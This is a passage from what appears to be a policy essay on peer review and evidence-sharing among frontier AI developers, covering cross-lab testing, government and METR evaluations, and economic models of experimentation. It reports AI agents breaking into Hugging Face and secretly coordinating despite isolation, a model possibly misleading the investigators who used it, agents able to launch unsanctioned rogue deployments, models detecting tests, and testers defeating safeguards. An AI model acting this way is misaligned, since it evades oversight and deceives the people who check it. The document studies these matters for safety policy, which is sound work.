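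Critics doubted that this had much effect. Bernard Casey and Michael Gold, who studied the exchanges on employment programmes in 2005, found that the learning was largely confined to a small circle of officials and experts. Comparison was also difficult in pensions and health care, which, when Sabel and Zeitlin wrote in 2007, lacked the common statistical indicators that governments had for employment and social inclusion. The EU's institutions could issue recommendations to a particular government only in employment and economic policy, and the government could ignore them.

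In 2005 the European Commission seemed to lose faith in the Open Method. Member states had made little progress towards the Lisbon targets, so the Commission proposed replacing much of the mutual review with separate talks between itself and each government. A campaign by social organisations, backed by some governments and the European Parliament, saved the method for social policy. Sabel and Zeitlin regard the Open Method as a clear example of experimentalist design. However, its history shows how easily a review can lose its comparative element, since two-way talks let a government explain itself without facing others that had done better.

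Reviewers get less candid reports when they are too close to enforcers. In 1994 the EU set up an agency in Bilbao to gather and spread information on health and safety at work. A study by Stijn Smismans, cited by Sabel and Zeitlin, found that member states were reluctant to report where they had applied the law badly because they feared the Commission would use the information against them in court. One interviewee told him that national representatives were "hardly interested in the reports of the other Member States" and cared mainly that the agency presented their own position correctly. AI developers have the same reason to be cautious about reporting their failures.

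### Rivals testing each other's models

The most direct attempt at peer review between frontier developers came in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. They used the ordinary programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

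The results were specific enough to be useful. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated users who wanted to do harm, while o3 did as well as Claude or better on many tests. OpenAI found that in one test of factual accuracy the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. As a result, they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models but also gave fewer correct answers. The two developers had handled this trade-off differently, and each could see the drawbacks of its own choice, which is what experimentalists hope peer review will make possible.

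The exercise was weaker on follow-up. Neither company had to explain its choices to the other or change anything, and they announced no timetable for a repeat. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model three weeks before the results came out, so the results can hardly have caused much of the improvement. Each company also saw only the other's finished models, so neither could judge how the other had decided they were safe to release.

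Such access is fragile between competitors. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

### Government testers

Government institutes do not compete with the companies whose models they test. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That autumn, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Their report on o1 compared its scores with those of earlier models from both companies.

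The clearest evidence that institute testing changes anything comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. The American institute, by then called CAISI, had found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Together they could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half of the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that the British and American testers had found a general method for getting past its safeguards, which led it to restructure them. The testers had received unusual access, including early versions of safeguards. In both cases the company made changes after seeing test results, and there is little sign of another explanation, so the cases come close to passing the test for policy learning. However, each set of findings led to changes only at the company tested. Nothing obliged other developers to look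 for the same weaknesses, whereas INPO would have required other nuclear plants to do so.

The institutes also compare developers, though they disclose less about safeguards than about capabilities. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models, mostly without naming them. It reported that expert testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A developer reading this would learn that much stronger safeguards were possible, but not whose they were or how they worked.

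In a third type of exercise, the institutes review each other. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. They found that small differences in test setup could change the scores. The international network then held further rounds on other languages and on AI agents. This is close to what the theory means by peer review, because the participants do the same work and have to explain differences in their results. It can make later comparisons of developers more reliable, but the exercises are about how to test models, and no developer has to justify its decisions.

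### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The reviewers with the deepest access come from non-profits, above all METR, a research group that measures how well AI models can act on their own. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) said it planned to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. A pilot followed in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

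For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

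On paper, this arrangement has almost everything a peer review needs. One competent body saw similar material from four rivals, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Companies could remove non-public information about themselves and could leave the exercise without an announcement. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back against redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

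METR deserves credit for these admissions, and the concessions may have been necessary to get four companies to take part. The concessions also mean that each company could learn about the industry's general condition from the public report, but not which of its rivals had a better way of monitoring agents.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both non-profit AI safety groups, examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents had found a way to communicate and had cooperated in the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

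The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, and each time they learned much more and revised their report. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, which it said were unredacted. It could remove non-public information from the published text.

OpenAI also helped define the scope of the investigation. The full version published by METR (2026) lists the seven questions that the two sides agreed to on 29 July. They cover which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the period under investigation and asked for the seventh question, whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The parties agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour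 had arisen in training.

METR had wanted a broader inquiry. Before the investigation, it had published a proposal for dealing with such incidents, which The Decoder reported included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and asking whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. A quick factual account was a reasonable place to begin, and other developers learned from it about a danger they could look for in their own systems. But they would probably have learned more from answers to the questions the parties left out, since those concern how to prevent a repetition.

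The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used one of OpenAI's models to analyse it, even though other copies of the model had taken part in the incident. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in the model's work and say they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Having access to the data therefore did not allow them to interpret it fully independently.

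OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report. It later changed some of its rules, though not necessarily because of the investigation.

#### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for frontier developers to slow down together. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. His proposals included embedding outside evaluators in the companies. Anthropic committed to this at once, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

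METR was already working at Anthropic, and its reports that autumn show how much the terms of access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on a single internal document for the first report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

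The second project was far more thorough. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR saw internal test scores and information on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. Anthropic plans much stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development once AI lets it make more than two years of progress in one. In August it had said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

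METR's findings, published on 5 November, cast doubt on this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

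This is the best example so far of a reviewer publicly challenging a developer's reasons. It also changed some beliefs, though not necessarily Anthropic's. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Other developers and the public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but it can also be justified on safety grounds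 if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. Either way, Anthropic wants to withhold much of what its rivals could learn from.

Embedded evaluators may have the same difficulty. If every developer has its own evaluator under a separate confidentiality agreement, each evaluator will know one company well and have nothing to compare it with. The pledges would contribute more to peer review if the evaluators asked common questions and could share at least some of the answers with each other.

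### Where developers already meet

Developers also have two forums where they could share findings without an outside evaluator. One is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. It publishes general guidance on topics such as safety testing, but not what its members tell each other, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members are learning.

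The other forum is the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs for companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice. It is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently, and it lets them comment on the Office's planned guidance. Its members would be suitable for a peer review, and its chair already receives reports from all of them. However, the AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so a company that described a failure to the others would also be describing it to its regulator. Smismans found the same problem in Bilbao.

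| Arrangement | What reviewers see | Are developers compared? | What the public sees | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Public models with some safeguards relaxed | Yes, by name | Both sets of results | No change clearly due to the exercise |
| British and American institutes | Models, some before release; sometimes details of safeguards | Capabilities by name; safeguards often anonymously | Selected results | Repairs to individual companies' safeguards |
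| International network of institutes | Models that all members can test | No, the comparison is of testing methods | Joint findings | Lessons about how to run tests |
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Deliberately not | One report on the industry | METR planned a repeat for late 2026 |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Messages and transcripts from one incident | No | A report subject to redaction | Used in OpenAI's own report |
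| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | No | Conclusions without most of the key evidence | Public disagreement over a threshold |
| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever members share | Not in public | General guidance | Unknown |
| Signatory Taskforce | Whatever signatories discuss | Not in public | Little | Unknown |

None of these arrangements does what INPO does. Those that compare developers by name mainly assess models, while those that examine companies internally avoid comparing them. None can require one developer to act on a lesson from another. Better comparisons would still leave some questions open, because there are so few developers and they differ in so many ways at once.

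### Secrecy, competition law and dependence

Some of these gaps exist for good reasons, most obviously to protect trade secrets. The usual remedy is a trusted reviewer who sees everything and publishes only conclusions. This helps the public more than it helps other developers, who need to know what to change. A reviewer could sometimes tell them without disclosing trade secrets. For example, it could warn a developer that supposedly isolated agents may be able to reach each other through shared software, without revealing anything about how a rival trained its model. METR's practice of stating when redactions affect its conclusions is also worth copying, because readers can then tell how much they have to take on trust.

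Competition law is a second obstacle. It generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a peer review in which several developers persuade another to delay a model could look like such an agreement. Sharing information about a security flaw carries much less legal risk. Developers can reduce the risk by sending information through an independent body, or by leaving any decision about a release to a public authority. Legislators can also create exemptions, as the US Congress did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

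Sharing test findings creates a security problem that INPO largely avoided. A detailed account of how testers defeated a safeguard may help another developer build a better one, but it could also help a criminal. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends delayed publication and tiered access, in which fewer people see more sensitive information. Both are sensible, provided that the most sensitive information still reaches engineers at other companies who can use it.

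The hardest obstacle is probably that reviewers depend on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, which removes one source of influence, but companies still provide the access and free use of their models. A company may deny future access to an evaluator that offends it.

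The European Medicines Agency, another of Sabel and Zeitlin's cases, is in a stronger position. It draws on a network of some 3,500 experts. Those on its committees and assessment teams must not have financial interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality, and they must declare their interests every year. More importantly, a company that wants approval for an innovative drug across the EU has to submit its evidence to the agency, so the reviewers do not need an invitation. AI evaluators would be in a similar position if a law gave them access, or if developers could not release certain models without an outside review. Even with a legal right, the evaluators would still need people with the necessary skills, many of whom work for developers or may want to.

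### Exchanging plans before a crisis

The reviews described so far examine existing models or past incidents. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, wants developers and others to compare what they would do in an emergency. He argues that safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed, which he calls the coordination gap.

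He proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps before an emergency. For example, a developer's plan might rely on a cloud company to shut down the servers at once, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order.

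Mengesha supports his case with experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough. He infers that people invest less when they are unsure what others will do. The experiments support his proposal only partly, because organisations would learn each other's plans from the registry but not where the danger begins.

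The proposal has two strengths as peer review. The plans would follow a standard form, so readers could compare them, and would show how an organisation expects to reach its decisions and the threshold at which it will act. Companies would also disclose less than if they shared results from their newest models. Mengesha still expects resistance, because developers benefit from keeping their intentions vague and rival states may be unwilling to share their assessments. He therefore suggests starting within one country or among a few willing participants, with procedures that others could join later. A company with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing resources, and one that failed to act at its own threshold could forfeit a bond.

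Mengesha also recognises that organisations might file impressive plans that they had neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Experimentalists would share this worry, since they want to compare results and a plan is only a prediction. He proposes holding regular exercises and updating the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The exercises would have to be demanding enough that a plan could fail in front of the other participants. Otherwise developers could file careful documents that nobody else had much reason to read, as member states did with their reports to Bilbao.

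## Why running different policies side by side may teach little

Experimentalists expect local units to learn by trying different approaches and comparing the results. Hidden failures and weak reviewers can prevent this, but some obstacles would remain even if everyone were candid and competent. Units may try too few new approaches because each would rather wait for the others to try them first. When their approaches differ, the results may not show which one works better.

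### Waiting for others to experiment

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The phrase became a standard argument for leaving decisions to the states. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, questioned whether federalism promotes innovation. Kotsogiannis and Schwager (2004), in *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems*, attribute her pessimism to political risk, because a governor whose experiment fails may lose the next election. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, instead credit her with describing free-riding, in which a state waits to copy a neighbour's successful experiment rather than running its own.

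According to Strumpf (2002), politicians in Rose-Ackerman's model do not react to each other's choices. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* presents a model in which they do. In this model, each government bears the whole cost of its own experiment but ignores what the results are worth to its neighbours, so governments usually experiment less than would be best for all of them together. The more alike governments are, the more useful their neighbours' results are to them, and the more tempted they are to wait for those results. Strumpf also recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. So the spread of a policy is poor evidence that anyone has examined it.

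### How much testing free-riding prevents

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out how far such a group falls short. (Economists call a choice between options with uncertain payoffs a "bandit", after an old name for a slot machine.) In their model, each actor divides its effort between a safe option, whose payoff it knows, and a risky one, which is either good for everybody or bad for everybody. "Risky" here means uncertain, not dangerous. One of their examples is health authorities choosing between an established drug and a new one.

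A good risky option produces successes at random times, and a bad one never does. All the actors see each other's results. The first success therefore settles the question, and until it comes they grow steadily more pessimistic. They have to decide when to give up. Let p be the probability they assign to the risky option being good. A group that wanted the highest joint payoff would keep testing until p fell to

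p* = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

where:

- s is the payoff per period from the safe option;
- g is the average payoff per period from the risky option if it is good, and is larger than s;
- N is the number of actors;
- μ is the rate at which actors discount the future, divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. It is high when actors are impatient or successes are slow to arrive.

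With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, the formula reduces to 1/(N + 2). One actor alone stops when p reaches 1/3, while twelve acting together continue until it reaches 1/14. An actor that cared only about its immediate payoff would stop at 1/2, where the two options have the same average payoff. The lone actor continues beyond that point because a success would let it use the better option from then on. The group of twelve continues much further because a success by any member would benefit them all.

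However, twelve actors who each pursue their own interest stop testing at 1/3, the same point at which a single actor would stop. Below that point, an actor expects to lose more than it gains by running another trial, even though the other eleven would gain too. Keller and colleagues show that adding more such actors does not increase the total amount of testing. The actors also test more slowly than a cooperating group would.

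Keller and colleagues do not discuss AI, but a developer choosing between an established way of monitoring its agents and an unproven one faces a similar decision. Suppose twelve developers each think the new method has a 50% chance of working, and that if it does work, a single developer testing it would take about ten years on average to get proof. The first two rows of this table show the model's results for the values above. The third row applies the solution for a lone actor to each developer separately.

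| Twelve developers | Stop when p reaches | Total trials before giving up, if none succeeds | Chance that a developer abandons a method that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act together and share results | 1/14 | 26 developer-years | 1 in 13 |
| Act separately and share results | 1/3 | 7 developer-years | 1 in 2 |
| Act separately and hide results | 1/3, each on its own evidence | 83 developer-years | 1 in 2 |

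Real developers might test even less, because much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people outside the company. If a working method were worth only 1.5 to the developer instead of 2, a lone developer would stop testing once its probability that the method works fell to 1/2, so a developer that began at 1/2 would have no reason to start.

In the same model, actors can come close to the cooperative amount of testing by taking turns at ever smaller trials, each of which encourages the next actor to continue. Companies seem unlikely to keep up such a delicate arrangement. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, describe a more plausible way to reduce the shortfall. An actor may test beyond the point where it would stop alone if its results could draw others back to the risky option and it could then learn from them. This cannot happen when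 the first success is conclusive, because the actor that achieved it has nothing left to learn. Evidence about AI safeguards is rarely so conclusive, so a developer that published a promising but uncertain result might gain from the trials that followed.

### Policies too different to copy

Free-riding also affects which policies people try. Callander and Harstad model two districts that want different things, such as a more or less market-oriented health service. Each district picks a policy, decides whether to pay for a trial, and can switch to the other's policy if its own fails. Switching is less attractive the further the other policy is from what the district wants. If the two districts planned together, each would therefore choose a policy somewhat closer to the other's preference, so that a success would be more useful to both.

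When districts decide separately, their policies may move apart instead. Each district wants the other to experiment, and can encourage this by making its own policy less attractive to copy. Suppose the districts' ideal policies are one unit apart, a trial costs 0.4 and succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 1. Suppose also that each district loses half the square of the distance between its policy and its ideal. Under Callander and Harstad's equations, the best joint plan puts the two policies half a unit apart. Districts deciding separately put them 1.2 units apart, so each chooses a policy more extreme than its ideal.

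This happens only when the districts differ moderately. If they are very similar, one experiments while the other waits, and if they are very different, each follows its own preferences and has little use for the other's results. A varied set of policies may therefore be less informative than it appears, because the variety itself makes the lessons hard to transfer.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that will later impose one of the policies on everyone. Each district then has a reason to experiment, to help its own policy win, and to choose a policy the other district could accept. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) quotes Callander as saying that such guidance is "exactly what's needed" to make the laboratories work. The drawback is that one district ends up with a policy that suits it less well. The EU's AI Office could set up a similar contest by announcing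 that it would base future guidance on the best-tested method. Each developer would then have a reason to run tests, but also to exaggerate how well its own method had done.

### What rivalry changes

Callander and Harstad assume at first that a district does not mind being copied, and Keller and colleagues assume that all results are public. Neither assumption fits AI developers. A developer that discovers a cheaper safeguard loses part of its advantage if a competitor adopts it. Rivalry may therefore lead developers to run more tests, because each can keep the benefits, but share less of what they learn. In the table above, developers that hide their results could spend 83 developer-years on trials, three times as many as a cooperating group. Each would still be as likely to abandon a working method as if it had spent seven and shared the results with the others.

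Rivalry also changes the reason for choosing policies that others cannot use. In Callander and Harstad's model, districts choose such policies to make their neighbours experiment, which benefits them only if they can see what the neighbours find. A developer that never sees its competitors' results lacks this motive, but it may still prefer a safeguard that works only with its own software because competitors would find it harder to copy.

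Reputation can instead encourage experiments. Kotsogiannis and Schwager add to the model an election for national office in which voters want the more able governor. Able governors try new policies to show their ability, and there can be more experiments than under a single national government. A developer that wants customers or regulators to see it as the safety leader might do the same, though it would probably favour experiments that look impressive over ones that could embarrass it.

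Other models differ on whether separate governments experiment more than a central one. Cai and Treisman (2009) find that central governments usually experiment too much, because of how politicians compete for votes. *Laboratories of Democracy*, an article in the *American Economic Journal*, finds that people learn more under decentralisation only if the districts are sufficiently alike. The results depend heavily on what the decision-makers want and can see. None of these models can show how much AI developers experiment, but they show that independence and variety do not guarantee experimentation.

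### What a clean record shows

In Keller and colleagues' model, one success is enough to show that an option is good. No single event can show that a policy prevents catastrophes, so the only evidence is a growing number of years without a disaster.

Suppose twelve developers each operate under a safety framework for three years, and none causes a catastrophe. If each developer had a probability q of causing one each year, the probability of this clean record over 36 developer-years would be (1 − q)<sup>36</sup>. That probability equals 0.05 when q is about 8 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on each developer's annual risk. If the true risk were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

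An annual risk of 8 per cent would be intolerable, so ruling out anything higher is little comfort. The record also does little to distinguish between more realistic levels of risk. If good frameworks left a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and poor ones left 1 per cent, a clean record would be 96 per cent likely under the good ones and 70 per cent likely under the poor ones. Someone who first thought good and poor frameworks equally likely should end up only 58 per cent confident that the frameworks were good.

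Ruling out even a 1 per cent annual risk at the same level of confidence would take about 300 developer-years, or 25 years for the twelve developers. That calculation pools all twelve, but comparing frameworks requires each developer's own record, and three clean years at one developer are compatible with an annual risk as high as 63 per cent.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the risk stays constant and that each developer-year provides independent evidence. Developers replace their models every few months, and a record from weaker models provides little evidence about stronger ones. If several developers rely on the same method, they may also share a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, in which case twelve clean records would provide little more evidence than one.

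### Near misses, drills and intermediate measures

People who manage rare disasters usually look for more frequent events, most obviously near misses. If two developers search their records equally thoroughly, and one finds five cases of an agent getting past its restrictions while the other finds twenty, the difference is probably not due to chance. Investigators can also learn from a near miss how a failure began and what stopped it, which they can't learn from a clean record.

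But the risk of catastrophe depends both on how often near misses occur and on how likely each is to get worse. A filter that stops clumsy attackers will sharply cut the number of near misses, but the risk of catastrophe may hardly change if skilled attackers still get through. Near misses can even make people overconfident. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. The seals had held each time, and NASA managers took this as evidence of a safety margin instead of treating the damage as a warning.

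Drills let developers learn without waiting for real events. A developer can hire people to attack its safeguards, or stage an emergency to see how quickly staff can shut an agent down. If the safeguards withstand 300 independent attacks, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent per attack. A team could obtain that result in weeks, whereas the twelve developers would need 25 years without a catastrophe to establish the same bound on the annual catastrophe rate per developer.

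However, the figure applies only to attacks like those in the drill. Three hundred variations on one trick are closer to one test than to three hundred, and a real attacker will look for a method the team did not try. Staff who know a drill is coming may also react faster than they otherwise would. Some models can detect tests and may behave better during them.

Intermediate measures track a step on the way to the final outcome, such as how long an expert takes to defeat a safeguard or what share of forbidden actions a monitoring system catches. Developers can record them frequently, and they often show which part of a defence needs work. They are useful only if an improvement in the measure makes a catastrophe less likely.

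In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats very well, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo. An AI safeguard could mislead its developer in a similar way. Training a model never to mention forbidden plans in its written reasoning would reduce the number of alarms, but it might also teach the model to conceal its plans.

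All three kinds of evidence are still much better than waiting for a disaster. They are most convincing when they agree, for example when a new safeguard slows hired attackers and the developer also finds fewer real breaches after an equally thorough search. Such agreement does not show how likely a catastrophe is, but it reduces the chance that the safeguard has merely improved one misleading number.

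### Twelve developers and many differences

Even if good measures exist and one developer does better on them than another, the difference may have little to do with their frameworks. Developers also differ in their models' capabilities, their users, what they allow the models to do and how much they spend on security.

Suppose a developer with a strict framework has 100 million users and 40 serious incidents a year, while one with a loose framework has 10 million users and 8 incidents. The strict developer has five times as many incidents but half as many per user. Even the per-user comparison may be misleading, because the strict developer's models might be more capable, or its users might include more professional hackers.

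Comparisons between developers' policies can be confounded, meaning that something other than the policy affects the outcome and varies along with the policy. This is especially a problem when developers adopt strict safeguards because their models are dangerous. Strict safeguards will then tend to accompany more incidents, much as hospitals with the best intensive-care units may have more deaths because they admit the sickest patients. A statistician with data on thousands of developers could compare those that were alike in most other respects, but this wouldn't work with only twelve, because the plausible explanations would outnumber the companies.

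Following one developer over time removes some of these differences, but developers often revise their frameworks around the time they release more capable models, so a change in incidents could result from either the new framework or the new models. Chance also affects each year's results. In Strumpf's model, an experiment's result is the sum of the policy's lasting quality and a random component that changes each period, and an observer sees only the total.

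It is also hard to tell who learned from whom. Callander and Harstad cite a model by Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showing that a policy spreading between governments often looks the same as each government learning on its own. If two developers adopt the same safeguard a few months apart, the second may have copied the first, or both may have reacted to the same problem.

### Producing evidence on purpose

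If ordinary experience provides so little evidence, governments can write rules that make developers and researchers produce better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call this evidence-generating policy and recommend several forms of it to California. They count simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to break a system as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. Regulators can often require randomised trials in medicine, but Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of testing AI too immature for that. Their broad definition suits rare catastrophes, because a government that counted only observed harm would have no evidence about a catastrophe until one happened.

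Calls for more evidence can also be an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies spent years pointing to inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. A government can reduce this danger by stating in advance which results would lead it to tighten a rule, relax it or leave it alone. Companies that expect different results can then agree to the same test, since none has to concede the argument beforehand.

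Disclosure is the most common form of evidence-generating policy, but the models of free-riding suggest that it is not enough. Secrecy wastes effort because developers repeat each other's failed trials. But if a law's only requirement is that they publish all their results, each has more reason to let the others do the testing. In the worked example, total trials could fall from 83 developer-years to 7, while the best amount is 26. A law that requires disclosure should therefore also require some tests or help pay for them.

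Independent researchers can supply some of the missing trials, because academics benefit from publishing a result even if every developer can use it. They usually have to try to defeat a safeguard to find out whether it works, but many developers' terms of service forbid this. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning protection from bans and lawsuits for people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly.

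#### Common tests

A common test gives every developer the same task under the same conditions, including attackers with the same time, tools and knowledge. It also has to separate the attackers' skill from the strength of the defence. If each of three teams attacks all three developers' safeguards, an unusually good team will affect all three results similarly rather than make one developer look weak.

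A common test still measures each safeguard together with the model it protects. A neutral laboratory could separate them by swapping the safeguards, as in this invented example:

| Share of attacks that succeed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 2% | 3% |
| Safeguard B | 5% | 6% |

If the laboratory had tested only the developers' own combinations, it would have seen 2 per cent against 6 and could not have explained the difference. The other two combinations show that safeguard A is better on both models and that the choice of model makes little difference. Developers would be reluctant to hand over their newest models for such tests, so a laboratory might have to begin with models that anyone can download, then check that the results also held for the newest ones.

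Any fixed test loses value as developers learn to do well on it. The organisers can keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly, as examiners do. They should also let developers use their own tests, which may catch dangers that the shared test misses.

#### Deliberate variation

The best way to deal with confounding is to assign treatments at random. A developer can do this without help from its competitors. Suppose it randomly assigns its internal agents to one of two monitoring systems and plants 1,000 harmless violations under each. One system catches 900 and the other 940. Because the assignment was random, the agents' tasks and users should be much the same in both groups, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. The developer has learned something about the monitoring systems themselves that it could not have learned by comparing itself with another company.

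Developers could also coordinate how they vary their methods. If several agreed to adopt a new safeguard, a coordinator could draw lots to decide who starts in January, April and July. Those still waiting could then be compared with those that had begun, and changes that affected the whole industry would show up in both groups. If there were several unproven methods, the coordinator could spread them across developers. Strumpf's model gives some support for this, since in it a government can learn more from an experiment that its neighbours are not already running. At least two developers should try each method, because otherwise nobody could distinguish the method's effects from those of the company using it.

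Random assignment also has limits. It works for safeguards that a developer can switch on for one group and off for another, but not for a company's board or its attitude to risk. Catastrophes would still be too rare to compare between groups, so researchers would have to rely on intermediate measures. It would also be wrong to withhold a protection that people have good reason to think necessary, so a fair trial compares two credible safeguards, both above a common minimum.

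AI developers cannot count on a failed experiment hurting only the developer that ran it, as Brandeis could hope when a state tried a new policy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. Early trials of an unproven safeguard should therefore use sealed simulations or weaker models, even though the results will be less informative about the models that matter most.

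## Revising the frameworks and the goals

A trial has little lasting effect in an experimentalist regime unless someone changes a rule because of it. In Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle, local units can revise their own plans alone, but they have to revise shared goals and measures with the centre. Both kinds of revision should follow from results that others have reviewed, and an outsider should be able to trace each revision to those results.

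Developers have revised their safety frameworks often since 2023. To judge whether these revisions reflect learning, outsiders first need to know what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that without a changelog or stated reasons, observers cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

### How much revision goes unannounced

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how many of the changes a reader could discover from what the developers published about them. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, and includes 43 framework files, nine companion documents and every explanation a developer gave for a revision. Some explanations were changelogs or blog posts, and Anthropic sometimes published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. xAI published no explanation for any of its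 four revisions.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only "may". Coders looked for each commitment's counterpart in the later version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. They also recorded new commitments. They counted a change as material, rather than as rewording, if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

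For each material change, the coders then asked what someone would learn from the developer's explanation alone. A change was announced if the reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the explanation mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has two versions:

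- strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

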